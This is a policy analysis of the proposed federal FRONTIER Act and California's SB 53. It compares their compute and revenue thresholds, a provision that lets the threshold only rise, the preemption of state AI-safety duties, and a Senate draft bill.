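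A difference in wording could affect how much compute counts toward the threshold. SB 53 also includes "other material modifications", while the House bill includes any "other substantial modification". Elsewhere, the House bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which has little to do with compute. A developer might use 0.8 × 10^26 operations for its first training run and another 0.3 × 10^26 to continue training on new text. Under the House bill, it could argue that the second stage did not count because it was not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a change in deployment. Under SB 53, the total would probably be 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

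The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. Those criteria could settle the question.

The bill differs more from SB 53 in its financial thresholds. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The House bill sets minimums for both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large frontier developer" has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a "very large frontier developer", the figures are more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All these figures include the developer's affiliates.

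The table applies the tests to four invented companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $60 million | $90 million | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Large |
| Research company with no product | None | None | $5 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
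| Established software company | $3 billion | $8 billion | $600 million | Heavier duties | Lowest tier |
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion | Heavier duties | Very large |

The spending test is better at identifying a start-up that raises billions of dollars and spends them on training. The research company would still have only the lightest duties, because a developer must also pass the revenue test to face heavier ones. Companies would also have to check their status more often, because the bill applies both tests on the first day of every month, while California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year.

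Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also publish a safety framework, register with Commerce and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed the framework. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to assess whether their precautions were good enough and report at least every six months.

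### A threshold that can only rise

Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the money tests, but the section gives no power to lower them. Executive Order 14110 did not restrict the Commerce Department in this way, and SB 1047 would have let California's GovOps raise or lower the bill's compute thresholds.

The restriction fits poorly with the standard for using the power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, after considering advances in algorithms and hardware, changes in training costs, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

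The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites rates of algorithmic progress at which an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between 2.8 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. An Under Secretary who concluded that the threshold should then be 2.5 × 10^25 would have to leave it at 10^26 unless Congress acted.

The bill requires a review of the threshold at least every two years, but the review covers only "whether an increase is warranted". The Under Secretary must publish the answer and the reasons for it. Those reasons could include a warning that the threshold was already too high, but the bill does not require one.

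It is less clear whether a later Under Secretary could undo an increase. Agencies can ordinarily repeal their own regulations, and repealing this one would seem to restore the statute's 10^26 threshold. A developer could argue that the repeal would lower the threshold, which section 3(f) does not allow. If a court agreed, a mistaken increase would last until Congress passed a new law.

The section also has a drafting problem because it refers to the definitions by letter, as in "subsection (l) of section 2", while the bill numbers them. Subsection (l) fairly clearly means the twelfth definition, "frontier model", since l is the twelfth letter. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the power covers the compute, revenue and spending thresholds.

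A threshold that can only rise makes planning easier. A developer that intends to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations would know that no agency could bring the model under the federal law by changing the threshold. Developers would also have notice of any increase, because the Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal and take comments, and the final regulation could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

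An increase would also change which models the government could stop. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the threshold rose to 10^27, the Secretary would generally lose that power over a model trained with 3 × 10^26. One exception is that an emergency order on a model would also cover fine-tuned versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs, whatever their own compute, unless the order provided otherwise.

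A developer below the new threshold would also lose some protection. Section 8 lets federal officials restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, and it gives the developer a hearing and the right to go to court. Officials could still try other powers against a model that no longer met the definition, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

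### Which state duties the bill would displace

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosures about how developers manage catastrophic risks, including their test results;
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents.

These areas cover most of what the three state laws require, including published safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and Illinois's audits. Trahan's summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

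States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate companies that only use AI systems, protect children and set rules for their own AI purchases. California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive, because the three areas concern what a developer discloses and who checks it, not how it treats its employees. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill itself gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Section 9 sets no end date for the preemption, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years.

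Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, since section 9 sets no later date, but some federal duties would start much later. Large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Commerce would have 180 days to create a system for receiving incident reports, so for up to six months a company could be free of state incident reporting before the federal system existed. A supporter's statement on Capitol Releases, a website that publishes congressional press releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

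The preemption clause is also broader than the federal definition. It protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which section 9(d) defines as an entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. So a company whose largest model used 10^22 operations would have no duties under the bill, but a state might still be unable to require it to disclose its catastrophic risks.

Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the federal rules address. That accurately describes the subjects the clause covers, but it does not resolve the problem of developers to whom the federal rules do not apply.

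### A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations

If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27 while California, New York and Illinois stayed at 10^26, the change would affect a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue that offers its models in all three states and whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have the full set of duties under SB 53 alone, but once the increase took effect it would no longer be a frontier developer under the federal bill and so would have no new federal duties.

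Whether state law would still apply would depend on how a court read section 9. On a broad reading, the company would be an AI developer and the state laws would impose duties on it in all three areas, so the states could not enforce those duties. The company would then be bound by neither the federal nor the state laws.

California could respond by citing the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk". Section 2 limits the term to risks from a frontier developer's frontier model, and section 9 uses it to describe the disclosures and audits that states may not require. Once the threshold reached 10^27, this developer's model would not be a frontier model, so its risks could not be "catastrophic risks" under the bill, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. On this reading, California could still require a safety framework and Illinois could still require an audit.

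That argument works less well for incident reports. Section 9 describes them as reports of safety or security incidents "involving an AI model", whether or not the incident involves a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. States would probably lose the power to require these reports on either reading. A developer might then have to publish a plan for handling the theft of its model's weights, but not have to tell any state if they were stolen.

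The text supports the narrower reading well, because section 2's definitions apply throughout the bill. The broader reading fits the sponsors' aim of a single national standard. Trahan's summary also describes preemption as matching the "governance functions" the bill occupies, which suggests that preemption depends on the kind of duty rather than the size of the model.

California might also argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since they took effect in January 2026. This argument is weaker because the clause stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors named SB 53 as a target.

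On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The updated bill would instead keep stronger state standards in force, making the federal law a floor. The developer in the example would still have no federal duties, but SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would apply to it in full.

| Duty for the developer at 3 × 10^26 | As introduced, broad reading | As introduced, narrow reading | Trahan's revisions |
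|---|---|---|---|
| New federal duties | None | None | None |
| State safety frameworks and model reports | Preempted | Still apply | Still apply |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Preempted | Still applies | Still applies |
| State incident reports | Preempted | Preempted | Still apply |

The last column assumes that a state duty counts as stronger when the federal law imposes no duty on that developer. Depending on the final wording, courts might instead compare the laws as a whole and find SB 53 weaker than the federal act, because SB 53 doesn't require audits and allows more time to report incidents. They could then displace all of SB 53, including its lower threshold, and the developer would again have no duties in California. Comparing the laws duty by duty for each developer would avoid this.

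The gap could include about 54 models by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. Some would belong to companies that also have a model above 10^27. Those companies would still be frontier developers under the federal bill, but its framework and reporting duties would not cover their smaller models.

Even under Trahan's revisions, California's own law might reopen the gap. If a federal regulation set a threshold of 10^27, SB 53 would require the California Department of Technology to match it in its recommendations, unless this conflicted with the act's purposes. California's legislators would then have to decide whether to keep covering the developer.

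### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

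The draft would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities" and override state AI laws. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would use a compute threshold, a capability test or a list chosen by officials.

That choice would matter more than it does under the House bill's reporting rules, because the government could stop a release. If the definition covered only the best models at any given time and the preemption clause displaced state laws for every AI developer, an older model could be free of both federal and state rules while remaining as dangerous as before.

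Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the FRONTIER Act, shows no action as of September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, so Trahan's revisions may matter most as a starting point for the next version.

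### One national standard or a federal floor

Supporters of a single national standard want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters praising the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Representative Scott Franklin stresses that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups free to build their products. Trahan also argued for a "single, clear national standard" in July, four months before she released her revisions.

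OpenAI has proposed a national standard in which Congress would copy recent state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the company's June blueprint, describes this plan as "reverse federalism". The three laws use the same definition, so copying it would initially leave coverage unchanged. After that, only the federal government could change the definition.

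The three state thresholds already match, but each legislature can revise its own. The main argument for a single definition is that it would remove this uncertainty, which is also why Maldonado wants a federal one.

Supporters of a floor worry that the federal standard could be too weak. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a similar objection in Roll Call. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. Under a floor, states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, and a mistake in one state's law would not bind the whole country.

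Most of this debate concerns duties, such as whether states may require audits, but section 3(f) makes it more important for definitions too. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary could only narrow the federal definition, and section 9 might stop states from covering the models left out. That combination is hard to justify even for someone who wants a single national standard, because such a standard could still let officials lower a threshold that missed dangerous models.

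A floor also has drawbacks. If the federal government raised its threshold to 10^27 because models below it had proved harmless, a nationwide developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 would still have to comply with state laws, so the change would save it little work. Developers would also have to keep watching several legislatures, the burden a national standard is meant to remove.

Congress could reduce both problems by preempting state law only for models that have duties under the federal act. A model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations would then be subject to one set of rules, and a state could still regulate one trained with 3 × 10^26. Raising the federal threshold would not by itself exempt a model from both laws. However, a smaller developer could face three state laws while its largest competitor faced only the federal one for its biggest model. Congress could limit that unfairness by letting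 the smaller developer choose to follow the federal rules instead of the state ones. Illinois already allows a similar substitution for federal standards that meet its conditions.
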